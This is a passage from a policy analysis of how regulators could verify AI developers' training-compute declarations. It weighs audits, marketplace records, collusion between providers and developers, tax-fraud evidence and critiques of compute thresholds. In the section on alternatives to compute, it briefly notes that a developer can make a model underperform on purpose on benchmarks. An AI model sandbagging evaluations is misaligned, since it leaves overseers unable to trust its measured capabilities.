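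The auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company reported, and that the company isn't using others they can't see. These two checks correspond to Baker and colleagues' claims about declared work, undeclared work and unknown clusters. A company that disguised training as customer service would fail the first check, and one that secretly rented extra chips would fail the second.

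The reports would not directly confirm a declaration under the AI Act, because an allocation doesn't give the total training compute for a named model. But to verify an allocation, auditors would need a list of the company's chips and a record of the jobs run on them. If they also recorded which model each training job belonged to, they could add up the total for that model. The proposal does not specify which measurements the auditors would rely on, so the auditors would face the same technical limits as a regulator.

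### When there is no building to inspect

Most of these instruments are designed for locked buildings with known owners. Kimpson's sensor works only if the operator can't touch it, and the working draft on network taps assumes guards or cameras. In a decentralised marketplace, the chips may be in hundreds of offices and spare rooms, where each owner can unplug whatever an inspector installs.

A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days at 50% utilisation needs about 2,570 H100s. If each owner has eight chips, the buyer has to rent from about 320 owners. Each owner's chips could perform 3 × 10²² FLOP in that time, or 0.3% of the European threshold, so compute accounting for any one owner would reveal nothing of concern.

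Shavit responds by treating all the owners as one. Suppose the regulator has a list of 100,000 marketplace chips and the hidden run uses 2,570 of them. The regulator would have to inspect only 89 chips, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of finding one that took part, assuming each has a usable log. The calculation is the same whether the chips are in one hall or 300 towns. Owners could send the selected chips to a neutral site, which Shavit suggests for data centres that don't want inspectors inside.

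This depends on knowing who has each chip. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, also favour tracking chips from the factory, partly because developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. That is reasonable for a large company, but less useful against an anonymous owner abroad who stops answering messages.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that if a tamper-proof processor travels with the chip and keeps a reliable record of the chip's work, the regulator can trust the record without having to find the chip. A marketplace could require such a processor for listing, much as some already require a benchmark. The regulator would then have evidence that neither the buyer nor the seller could edit, provided the processor could resist tampering by an owner with unlimited time alone with it.

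Baker and colleagues concede that training spread across thousands of consumer devices would defeat the chip-based and sensor-based methods. They expect whistleblowers to remain useful because so many people would have to take part. But on a marketplace, an owner who rents out eight chips through an automated platform may not know what the buyer is training, and so has nothing to report. The people who know work for the buyer, and there may be only a few of them.

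Shavit deliberately leaves out consumer devices, since monitoring them would mean monitoring people's personal computers. He accepts that unmonitored chips set a lower limit on the size of run his system can reliably detect. At 50% utilisation, 20,000 marketplace chips as fast as H100s could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days. If those chips stayed outside the system, the regulator could not rule out a hidden run of up to that size, unless slow connections between the owners' machines kept utilisation well below 50%.

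## The case against building such checks

Inspections, network taps and proofs cost money or reveal confidential business information, and they give the regulator one number per model, its training compute. Some critics doubt that this number is still a good guide to what a model can do. Others would regulate companies rather than individual models, in which case the exact count would matter little. Providers and their customers also have reasons to object to the records the checks would create.

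### A weaker guide to capability

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She credits better data and training methods. The example is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters (C ≈ 6ND). A small model trained on a great deal of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little.

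Later models are harder for defenders of thresholds to account for. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which does better when it spends more computation on a question before answering. A training total leaves out that computation because it happens after training. That month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

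According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's output, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

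Erben and colleagues defend thresholds, but they agree that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They attribute this to reasoning models like o1, training data generated by other models, and updates so frequent that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one. In one example, fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. In another, a round of training on answers graded by a second AI model raised a 405-billion-parameter model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. That round used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the model's original training compute.

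The definition of the total is also unclear. If a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 10²⁵, though they admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. Inspectors could confirm all ten figures exactly without settling which total the developer should declare. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a new model trained below the threshold should count as above it if the developer used a better design discovered by a model above the threshold.

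### Compute as a first filter

The usual reply is that a threshold only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler would let tests of a model's capabilities determine what its developer must do about the risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Erben and colleagues' main answer to Hooker is that the Commission can still designate a dangerous small model on other grounds if the threshold misses it. They would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ to do so. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends this use of compute, arguing that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have so far consistently been those that took the most compute to train.

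Some newer evidence suggests that compute still works as a rough guide to capability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after post-training. They then tested whether a line fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring at or below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, however, the attainable score at a given amount of compute kept rising.

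The evidence here partly supports both camps. Mathematics is one of the subjects in which o1 improved most, so the filter is drifting where the critics said it would. Including compute also helped less than one might expect. Across all six benchmarks, the average calibration error on newer models was 2.2% for the curve that used compute and 3.6% for a single fixed score that ignored it. These comparisons over time covered openly available models up to March 2025, so they may not hold for the leading companies' models today.

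Nobody has a clearly better measure than training compute to put in the law. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, but loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to move away from thresholds for models, concede that no one has devised a better proxy than compute.

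The reply that the threshold is only a first filter supports requiring declarations more than it supports expensive checks on them, because a rough filter needs only a rough figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. But developers have the most reason to cheat just above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP took only 1.3% as much compute as the leaders. Catching its developer may not justify a network tap in every server room. The checks would be worth more if the Commission raised the threshold to follow the frontier, because the borderline models would then be among the most capable.

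The evidence supports an objection only to paying for precision that the filter can't use. It doesn't show that compute is useless for predicting capability. If compute were useless for that, even a free check would be pointless, and so would the declaration.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by applying the law to large developers. Their sample text covers a company if it spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with American banking and insurance, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the institution's size. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

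They also think a rule about models misses some of the danger. A company might let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, none of them above any threshold. A company-level rule could require regular reports on new capabilities and precautions across everything the company is building, without anyone having to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

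Ball and Ramakrishnan object to verification. They argue that because so many definitions of training compute are defensible, developers will choose the ones that keep them under the threshold, and regulators will respond with audits. They expect these audits to burden companies and use up scarce government staff "without any commensurate gain in actual safety or security."

A spending rule would make small errors in the compute count irrelevant, but it would also exempt many developers. At $2.50 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, renting H100s for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million. A company could do more than 50 such runs a year before its spending on chips alone exceeded $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for regulating those.

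A regulator would have to verify spending too. A developer could divide its research budget among several subsidiaries, for example. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. This seems right for the largest developers. But Erben and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to measure even the cost of training a single model, since it is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Disputes over what counts would therefore continue, but they would be about accounting rather than engineering.

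If a company-level law requires safety plans and reports, a regulator can mostly ignore the compute totals for individual models, but if it limits how the company uses its chips, the regulator needs more records than before. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job and its chip-hours, so that auditors can check what share goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, slowing development would cut that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

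The entity-based argument is a reason for legislators to change the law, but it gives the AI Office little reason to leave today's declarations unchecked. As long as duties depend on the compute figure, a developer that understates it can avoid costs that its honest competitors have to pay.

### Trade secrets and surveillance

Even billing records show the size and timing of a developer's runs, and developers closely guard information about their work. Anthropic gave METR, a research group that evaluates AI risks, extensive access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers catch up.

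Governments could also misuse the records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports using compute as a point of control, but calls it a "double-edged sword" that could also be used to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. A system that reports every large customer also covers many that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Suppose providers have 2,000 large customers, of whom 20 are training models above the threshold. If software classifies 95% of each group correctly, it will flag 19 of the 20 developers and 99 of the other customers.

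Training compute is a weak proxy for capability, and correcting for that could make monitoring more intrusive. If capability depends increasingly on computation at the time of use, a regulator might want to monitor that computation too. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. A training run involves one developer and a few providers, whereas the requests come from the public.

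Some customers use decentralised marketplaces because no central company can watch what they do there. A start-up, for example, may have good reason not to train its model on a cloud whose owner sells a competing one. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball calls identifying every data-centre customer "massively burdensome". He fears that attempts to control AI development will drive much of it out of sight, as the war on drugs did with drugs.

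The best reply is to collect only total chip-hours and request logs only when the totals disagree. Leading developers have already voluntarily published more than that. Anthropic has released figures on how it divides its compute, and OpenAI has published its pre-training loss over time. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registering a large system with the government has little downside. That argument is persuasive for a total in a confidential file, but much less so for a live feed from the provider's network.

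Totals don't keep a customer anonymous, because the regulator has to know whose total it is. Only an exemption for small customers would do so. If the rules covered only customers who rent at least a tenth of the compute needed to reach the European threshold, anyone using fewer than about 690,000 H100-hours, worth $1.7 million, could remain unidentified. But a large developer could then pose as a dozen small customers.

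### Who bears the cost

A reporting system costs roughly the same whether a provider has 300 chips or 300,000. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year. A provider that rents out 300 H100s around the clock at $2.50 an hour earns about $6.6 million a year, so it would spend 7.6% of its revenue on the system. A cloud company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.005%. Sacks similarly argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ would impose costs on smaller developers and could give the richest laboratories an edge.

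For years, thresholds spared small companies almost automatically. While progress came from ever-larger pre-training runs, regulators could concentrate on the few big companies best able to carry the burden (Caputo, 2025). Targeting only those companies becomes harder as compute gets cheaper and small models improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Even the higher threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend would then cover far more than the 10 to 20 models they have in mind, unless the Commission raised it again.

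Exempting small customers would also relieve small providers. A provider with 300 H100s can supply at most 648,000 chip-hours in 90 days, so it would never have to file if the 690,000-hour limit applied to each 90-day period. It could still choose to keep its invoices in a standard form at little cost.

Strict counting can also discourage safety training. A company at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might skip a last round of it to stay under the threshold, and better checks by the regulator make this more tempting. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists avoiding such disincentives among the aims of a good standard. Erben and colleagues advise against solving the problem by exempting safety training, because the same training often makes a model more capable.

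The objections about secrecy and cost are much weaker against totalling existing invoices than against inspections or network taps. A check that better protects secrets can also cost more. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect a developer's secrets better than an inspection, but they need a great deal of extra computation, which a small developer would find harder to afford than showing an inspector its logs.

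## Whether provider and developer would misreport together

Matching a provider's report with a developer's works only if at least one of them is true. Supporters expect that at least one usually will be, because a provider that falsifies its books takes a large risk mainly for its customer's benefit. People who would rather re-run the computation or install sensors don't want to rely on the provider's honesty. No regulator yet collects paired reports on compute rentals, so the best evidence comes from other markets and from taxation, where buyers and sellers have long had reasons to agree on a false record.

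### Inventing a rental and hiding one

A buyer and seller who cooperate can record a sale that never happened, or leave out one that did. On retail platforms, some sellers arrange fake purchases of their own goods to collect good ratings. A developer that wants to stay under a compute threshold would instead want to leave out chip-hours it actually used.

Escrow protects a buyer and a seller from each other, so it doesn't stop two companies that trust each other from inventing a rental or hiding a real one. If they invented a rental like the earlier one, of 64 chips for $115,200, the developer would pay into escrow and confirm delivery, and the provider would collect the money and quietly return it. With a platform fee of 5%, this would cost them $5,760, and the platform would have a record of 46,080 chip-hours that nobody used. If they wanted to hide a real rental, the developer would pay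 the provider directly. They would save the fee, and the platform would have nothing to record.

A provider and developer who hide a rental may also have to invent another to account for the hours. If a regulator compares a data centre's capacity with its declared uses, the hidden hours will appear as a gap unless the provider bills them to a customer who doesn't exist or to a real one who didn't use them. Evidence about invented sales is therefore relevant to hidden training, although it shows more about how easily two parties can agree on a false record than about how often they would use one to hide compute.

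### When joint misreporting pays

Let G be what the provider and developer gain together from a false figure, p the chance of detection, F the fines and S the stakes they would lose, such as deposits with a marketplace. Their expected penalty is p × (F + S), so on average joint misreporting pays if

G > p × (F + S)

Suppose G is €5 million, mostly the cost of the duties that the developer avoids. If p is 5%, F + S must exceed €100 million to deter the provider and developer. If F + S is €15 million, p must exceed one third. These figures assume that the pair keep the gain even when caught. If the regulator can recover it, G also counts towards the penalty.

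The totals matter more than how the two companies divide them, because the developer can pay the provider for its help. Suppose the developer risks a fine of €15 million and the provider risks a deposit of €10 million. If p is 5%, the developer's expected loss is €750,000 and the provider's is €500,000. Any secret payment between €500,000 and €4.25 million leaves both better off. A deposit large enough to deter the provider on its own may therefore be too small if the developer can compensate it.

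The AI Act caps fines at €15 million for a developer with turnover below €500 million, and only a developer with turnover of at least €3.3 billion could be fined €100 million. These fines don't apply to companies that only rent out chips, so F currently comes only from the developer. The provider mainly risks its reputation, unless it has a deposit at stake or other laws against false records apply.

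### Proof of storage without a real customer

Compute marketplaces could have the same problem with invented customers as Filecoin, a decentralised network on which owners rent out digital storage. Filecoin's providers must prove cryptographically that they are storing the data they accepted. Filecoin's *Storage market* also describes a scheme to reward providers for storing valuable data, in which a deal with a verified client counts ten times as much towards their rewards. A provider could exploit this by posing as its own client and storing worthless data. The proofs would correctly show that it had stored the data, but not that anybody wanted it.

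Payments don't help much to identify real clients, because most deals carry no payment on the blockchain, according to *What is Direct Data Onboarding (aka Direct FIL+)?*. Filecoin relies instead on "allocators", who question clients about who they are and what they want to store, according to its *Verified deals*. The Filecoin Foundation's *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update* (2025) also asks allocators to test whether public data can be downloaded and to check providers' records. The foundation's *How FIDL is Enhancing Transparency and Accountability in Fil+* lists client diversity among the measures of a provider's quality.

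These precautions suggest that even strong proof of delivery doesn't establish whether the buyer is independent of the provider, so the network has to check that by other means. A compute marketplace would have the same problem if a provider invented a customer to account for hours of hidden training. The precautions don't show how common self-dealing is.

### False invoices that match

Tax authorities have measured invented sales more directly. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) studied 811 fake firms in Ecuador that issued receipts for goods they never supplied, which their clients used to claim tax deductions. In 2015, more than 7,000 firms, or 4.7% of potential clients, claimed at least one such purchase. On average, the false receipts made up 14.1% of the value of these clients' purchase deductions. Both percentages are minimum figures, since the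 tax authority had probably not found all the fake firms.

The receipts were often for round amounts, and they were relatively common at the end of the tax year, when a client could see how large a deduction it needed. Many were for just under $5,000, the amount at which firms had to pay through a bank. A regulator could look for similar patterns in compute rentals. If it exempted small customers from reporting, it should expect some rentals to fall just below the limit.

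Ecuador's tax authority recovered money by pursuing the fake firms' clients, because the firms could vanish and reappear under new names. It told more than 1,500 clients that it had detected the false purchases and asked them to correct their returns. Within three months, they reported an extra $20.6 million in income tax, although many never replied. An AI regulator could likewise focus on the developer, which is easier to find than an anonymous chip owner.

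Pakistan's experience with tax evasion shows why matching records alone can miss such arrangements. Waseem (2020), in *Overclaimed Refunds, Undeclared Sales, and Invoice Mills*, distinguishes one-sided evasion, which the tax authority can detect by comparing the buyer's and seller's records, from two-sided evasion, in which the records agree. In one form of two-sided evasion, a firm sells goods to a shop but records the buyer as an exporter, who can claim a tax refund on them. The shop can then sell the goods off the books. The goods are real, the seller pays its tax and the invoices match, but the customer's name is false. A compute provider could similarly record a developer's chip-hours under another customer's name.

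Waseem estimated the evasion using a reform that cut the VAT rate in five industries from 15% to zero, which removed most of the reason to lie. Reported purchases and sales in those industries fell sharply compared with other industries, which he attributes mainly to firms no longer inflating them. He also examined "invoice mills", firms that do no real business and exist to sell invoices. In 2004, exporters used 97% of the tax credit on the mills' invoices to claim refunds. Those invoices accounted for about 37% of the excess refunds he estimates exporters claimed that year. The authority usually blacklisted a mill only after its busiest period, by which time clients had already used the invoices.

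The 37% depends on Waseem's uncertain estimate of total excess refunds. He estimated overall evasion in the five industries at 77% of the tax due in his working paper, but at 31–46% of potential revenue in the published version (2023). The mills' existence is much better established than their share of the fraud.

### What mismatches can miss

Uganda's tax authority receives a report from both sides of each sale between VAT-registered firms. Almunia, Hjort and colleagues compared these reports for 22,388 firms between 2013 and 2016 in *Strategic or Confused Firms?* (2024). For each pair of firms, the buyer's and seller's monthly totals differed 79% of the time. In most of these cases, one side had reported no transactions.

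Some of the differences were mistakes. Almunia and colleagues estimated which firm was responsible from each firm's pattern of discrepancies with all its partners, and classified 25% of firms as misreporting in a way that raised their own tax. After subtracting these errors, they estimate that misreporting cost the government $384 million. This estimate covers only firms that misreported without their partner's cooperation. If a buyer and a seller agreed on the same false amount, their reports would be among the 21% that matched.

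Results from Kenya are more encouraging, though they leave the same uncertainty. *Revenue consequences of VAT misreporting in Kenya* (Otindo, Muguchu and Sørensen, 2026) analysed matched records from 2016 to 2023, when the authority introduced electronic invoices and briefly tried automatic cross-checks. The share of monthly transactions that both sides reported rose from 17% to 44%. In early 2016, buyers claimed over 10 billion shillings a month more tax than sellers reported, but this gap had disappeared by the end of 2023. Better administration probably explains much of this, although the study doesn't isolate the effect of any one reform. Closer agreement between the two reports is good evidence that record-keeping improved, but weaker evidence that taxpayers became more honest.

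Firms may respond to a mismatch in one declared figure by changing another, as some did in Ecuador. The tax authority there notified firms whose declared revenue was lower than other records indicated. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that most didn't respond. When the authority gave firms its own revenue figure, those that responded raised their declared revenue to match it. But they also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue according to an earlier version of the study, so the authority collected little more tax.

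A developer could respond in the same way without any help from its provider. Suppose it has to report all 7.4 million chip-hours in the earlier example, which put it above the European threshold at 40% utilisation. If it reports 37% utilisation instead, the total falls to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. When a developer can so easily change its unverified utilisation figure, it has less reason to pay the provider to help falsify the verified chip-hours. Low rates of collusion would then suggest that the check had left an easier way to cheat.

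### Turning colluders against each other

An authority can also try to make the colluders distrust each other. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents contracts meant to do this for a client that pays two cloud companies to do the same calculation and compares their answers. Doing the calculation costs money, so both companies would profit by skipping it and agreeing on a plausible wrong answer.

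Under the first contract, each company pays a deposit. If their answers match, the client pays both and returns the deposits. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation. A company that gave the wrong answer loses its deposit, which pays for the repeat and leaves a bonus for the honest company. Honesty is the best choice for both as long as

d > c + h

where d is the deposit, c is the cost of the calculation and h is the third party's fee.

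Suppose each company receives $100 for a calculation that costs it $60, the deposit is $400 and the third party charges $250. The deposit exceeds $60 + $250 = $310, so the condition holds. But the companies can respond with a secret contract in which Company A pays B a bribe of $50 and each deposits another $550, which it loses to the other if it breaks the agreement.

| Answers submitted | Results with the client's contract alone | Results with the secret contract as well |
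|---|---|---|
| Both correct | A +$40, B +$40 | A +$40, B +$40 |
| Both the same wrong answer | A +$100, B +$100 | A +$50, B +$150 |
| A wrong, B correct | A −$400, B +$190 | A +$150, B −$360 |
| A correct, B wrong | A +$190, B −$400 | A −$410, B +$200 |

With the client's contract alone, A and B each do better by answering correctly, whatever the other does. Once the secret contract is added, B does better by submitting the wrong answer whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will submit it too.

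Dong and colleagues therefore add a third contract, which rewards a company for betraying its partner. A company can submit the agreed wrong answer and secretly tell the client about the collusion. It keeps its deposit in the secret contract because it did what it promised, and the client exempts it from punishment and pays it a reward. Only one company can claim this exemption, and the client penalises false accusations. Anyone who proposes collusion must now expect the partner to accept and then report it. They prove that with all the contracts in place, two companies that each maximise their own profit will stay honest. They also ran the contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain, for under $1 each in transaction fees.

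The proof assumes an honest client, which is reasonable in a marketplace because the client wants the right answer. But when a developer colludes with its provider to under-declare compute, the developer is the client, and it won't offer the provider a reward for exposing it. The regulator would have to take the client's place by promising immunity and a reward to whichever company reports the other first. Competition authorities make similar offers to members of price-fixing cartels.

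Such an offer has to outweigh the value of the relationship. A provider that expects €20 million in future profit from a developer won't betray it for €2 million, and other customers might leave if it did. Dong and colleagues also assume that the parties receive no money or other benefit from outside the contracts. They suggest larger deposits where this is false, but a regulator may not know how large the outside benefit is.

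The contracts seem better suited to checking the auditors, because the regulator would be an honest client. It could pay two companies to re-run the same sample of training steps. The earlier problems of exact repetition and disclosure would still apply.

### Liars who want their answer accepted

*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) starts from a different weakness of dishonest participants. They usually earn nothing if the client rejects their answers. Conventional error correction assumes attackers will cause any damage they can, so it typically needs an honest majority. Attackers who want their answers accepted have to keep their lies moderate, which the client can exploit.

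In their model, a data collector asks several computers for the same number. Honest answers are off by at most Δ in either direction. The collector accepts the answers if the highest and lowest are no more than η × Δ apart, and then takes their midpoint. The collector announces η in advance, and the attacker chooses its lie accordingly.

In one example with a single honest computer and Δ = 1, the collector accepts only 37% of the time if it sets η to 2, the widest gap that honest answers can produce. The typical error is then about 1.4. This collector values acceptance highly, so its best η is 6.75, which raises acceptance to 81% but also raises the typical error to about 3.2. In another example, the two sides' aims conflict so much that the collector never accepts anything.

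The attacker gains nothing by adding more fake computers, because only the highest and lowest answers count. This would be useful in a decentralised marketplace, where one person can open many accounts. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the model from single numbers to lists of numbers, such as the gradients used in training. According to *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026), another extension covers training over many rounds.

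The model has two limits when applied to declarations. First, it works only if at least one party reports honestly. If the provider and developer both report 6.0 million chip-hours instead of 7.4 million, their reports match, and the regulator would accept them at any setting. Second, the model is most reassuring when moderate lies do little harm, but a moderate lie is enough for a developer slightly above the threshold to avoid the duties.

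A regulator does have one advantage over the data collector, which needs an answer to continue its work. The regulator can investigate when the provider's and developer's reports disagree, so it has less need to accept a wide gap between them.

### How many people have to keep the secret

*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) offers the more hopeful theory that large firms evade less because more employees could inform on them. Anyone who knows what the firm's records contain might report evasion after a quarrel, out of conscience or for a reward. If n people know about a false declaration and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, the probability that none of them does is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 300 insiders and q = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

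Adding insiders to the condition for joint misreporting shows how much they could matter. Suppose G is still €5 million, an audit has a 5% chance of detecting the false report, and any insider who talks provides enough evidence to prove it.

| People who know | Chance of detection from audits and insiders | F + S needed to deter a gain of €5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | €100 million |
| 10 | 14% | €36 million |
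| 50 | 43% | €12 million |
| 300 | 95% | €5.2 million |

With 36 insiders, a total penalty of €15 million would be just enough.

The result depends on whom we count. Hundreds of people may work on a large model, but most never see the declaration and couldn't say whether its total was right. An engineer can know that a run lasted five extra days without knowing that the company left those days out of the declaration. The people who know both might be a few executives, a lawyer, someone in finance and one or two contacts at the provider. With ten such people, the misreporting would stay secret 90% of the time. Their decisions also aren't independent, because they may have the same loyalties or own stock in the same company.

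The tax evidence is mixed. In Ecuador, larger firms were more likely to use fake receipts, contrary to what a simple version of the theory predicts. Fake purchases also made up a larger share of deductions at larger firms, except among the very largest, where the share fell. The leading cloud companies and developers are probably more like these very large firms than like a typical Ecuadorian company, but the drop could also mean that the largest firms have subtler ways to reduce their taxes.

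Rewards could make insiders more willing to talk. If a reward raised q, each insider's chance of talking, from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one of ten insiders talking would rise from 10% to 26%. The regulator would also need to protect informants from dismissal. It would need to investigate quietly, since an invented accusation could harm an innocent company.

Anonymous chip owners on a decentralised marketplace add little to n. They can see the hours and the payment, but often not what the buyer is training, let alone what it told a regulator, so q is close to zero for each of them. The buyer can leave their chips out of its declaration without needing them to agree or stay silent.

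The chip owners' records would still be useful if somebody collected them. Each owner could confirm a small part of the run, and the platform might be able to link the parts to one customer. The few people who run the platform are therefore more promising witnesses than the hundreds who own the chips.

### Who audits, and who pays

Random audits don't depend on anyone's conscience. If F + S is €15 million and an audit detects 90% of false reports, the regulator has to audit at least 37% of declarations to reach the required detection rate of one third. If only 20 developers file in a year, that means eight audits, which is manageable, though the same rate would be unworkable for a tax authority with millions of taxpayers.

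Audits help only if the auditors are independent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. Many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

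For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

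A regulator could copy the arrangement by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning auditors itself. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few firms understand large training runs, and those that do may hope for other work from the same developers. Auditors of compute also can't always repeat a measurement later, whereas the Gujarat team could return to a chimney and measure it again.

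### A trial with planted false reports

A regulator could run a trial to measure p for compute rentals, since neither tax data nor game theory can supply its value. It could recruit companies with 200 ordinary rentals between them and secretly ask the buyer and seller in 50 of those rentals to under-report their chip-hours by a quarter. The auditors wouldn't know which reports were false, and each pair would receive a bonus if the auditors failed to catch them. If the auditors caught 40 of the 50, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. A larger trial could also randomly vary the reward for informing on a partner, the number of staff who know about the false report, and how the auditors are paid.

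The trial would show how often the checks detect collusion, but not how often real companies attempt it. To estimate that, the regulator would have to thoroughly audit a random sample of real declarations that match the providers' reports. If audits always detected false declarations and 59 audits found none, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of matching declarations were false. If the trial had shown that audits miss one false declaration in five, the regulator would need 74 audits. With 20 declarations a year, those would take almost four years.

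A low detection rate in the trial would be informative much sooner. If G is €5 million and F + S is €15 million, joint misreporting would still be profitable at any detection rate below one third, even if every real declaration audited so far had been honest.

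## Whether a record of delivery shows how much training was done

Even if the provider and the developer are both honest and the delivery record is accurate to the hour, the regulator still has to work out how much training took place in those hours. Marketplaces don't have to do this, because their checks only need to show that the buyer got at least what it paid for.

### At least, or no more than

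A developer that rents 64 chips will complain if only 60 of them work. If the provider leaves another 16 switched on free of charge, the developer has no reason to complain, the benchmarks still pass and the escrow program pays out as usual. The whole system checks for shortfalls, but a regulator that suspects under-declaration needs to know that the developer used no more compute than it declared.

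To clear a developer, the regulator needs an upper limit on its training compute that is below the threshold. To show that a declaration is too low, it needs a lower limit that is above the declared figure. No single kind of evidence gives it both:

| Evidence | Lower limit on training compute | Upper limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | None, because the chips may have been idle or doing other work | The billed hours at peak speed, for the chips on the invoice |
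| Re-run samples of training steps | Roughly the steps on record | None, because the developer may have left steps out |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The steps that the proof covers | None, unless outside evidence shows that no steps are missing |

The regulator can combine the proof of training steps with the invoiced chip-hours. If the proven steps would have kept the chips busy for 95% of those hours, only 5% remains for anything else. Compute accounting uses the same reasoning. But the regulator has to know how long the steps should have taken, so it needs a reliable way to convert chip-hours into FLOP.

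### Converting Meta's chip-hours

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the conversion because Meta published the figures for both estimation methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If every chip had run at that speed for every hour, the total would have been

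(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

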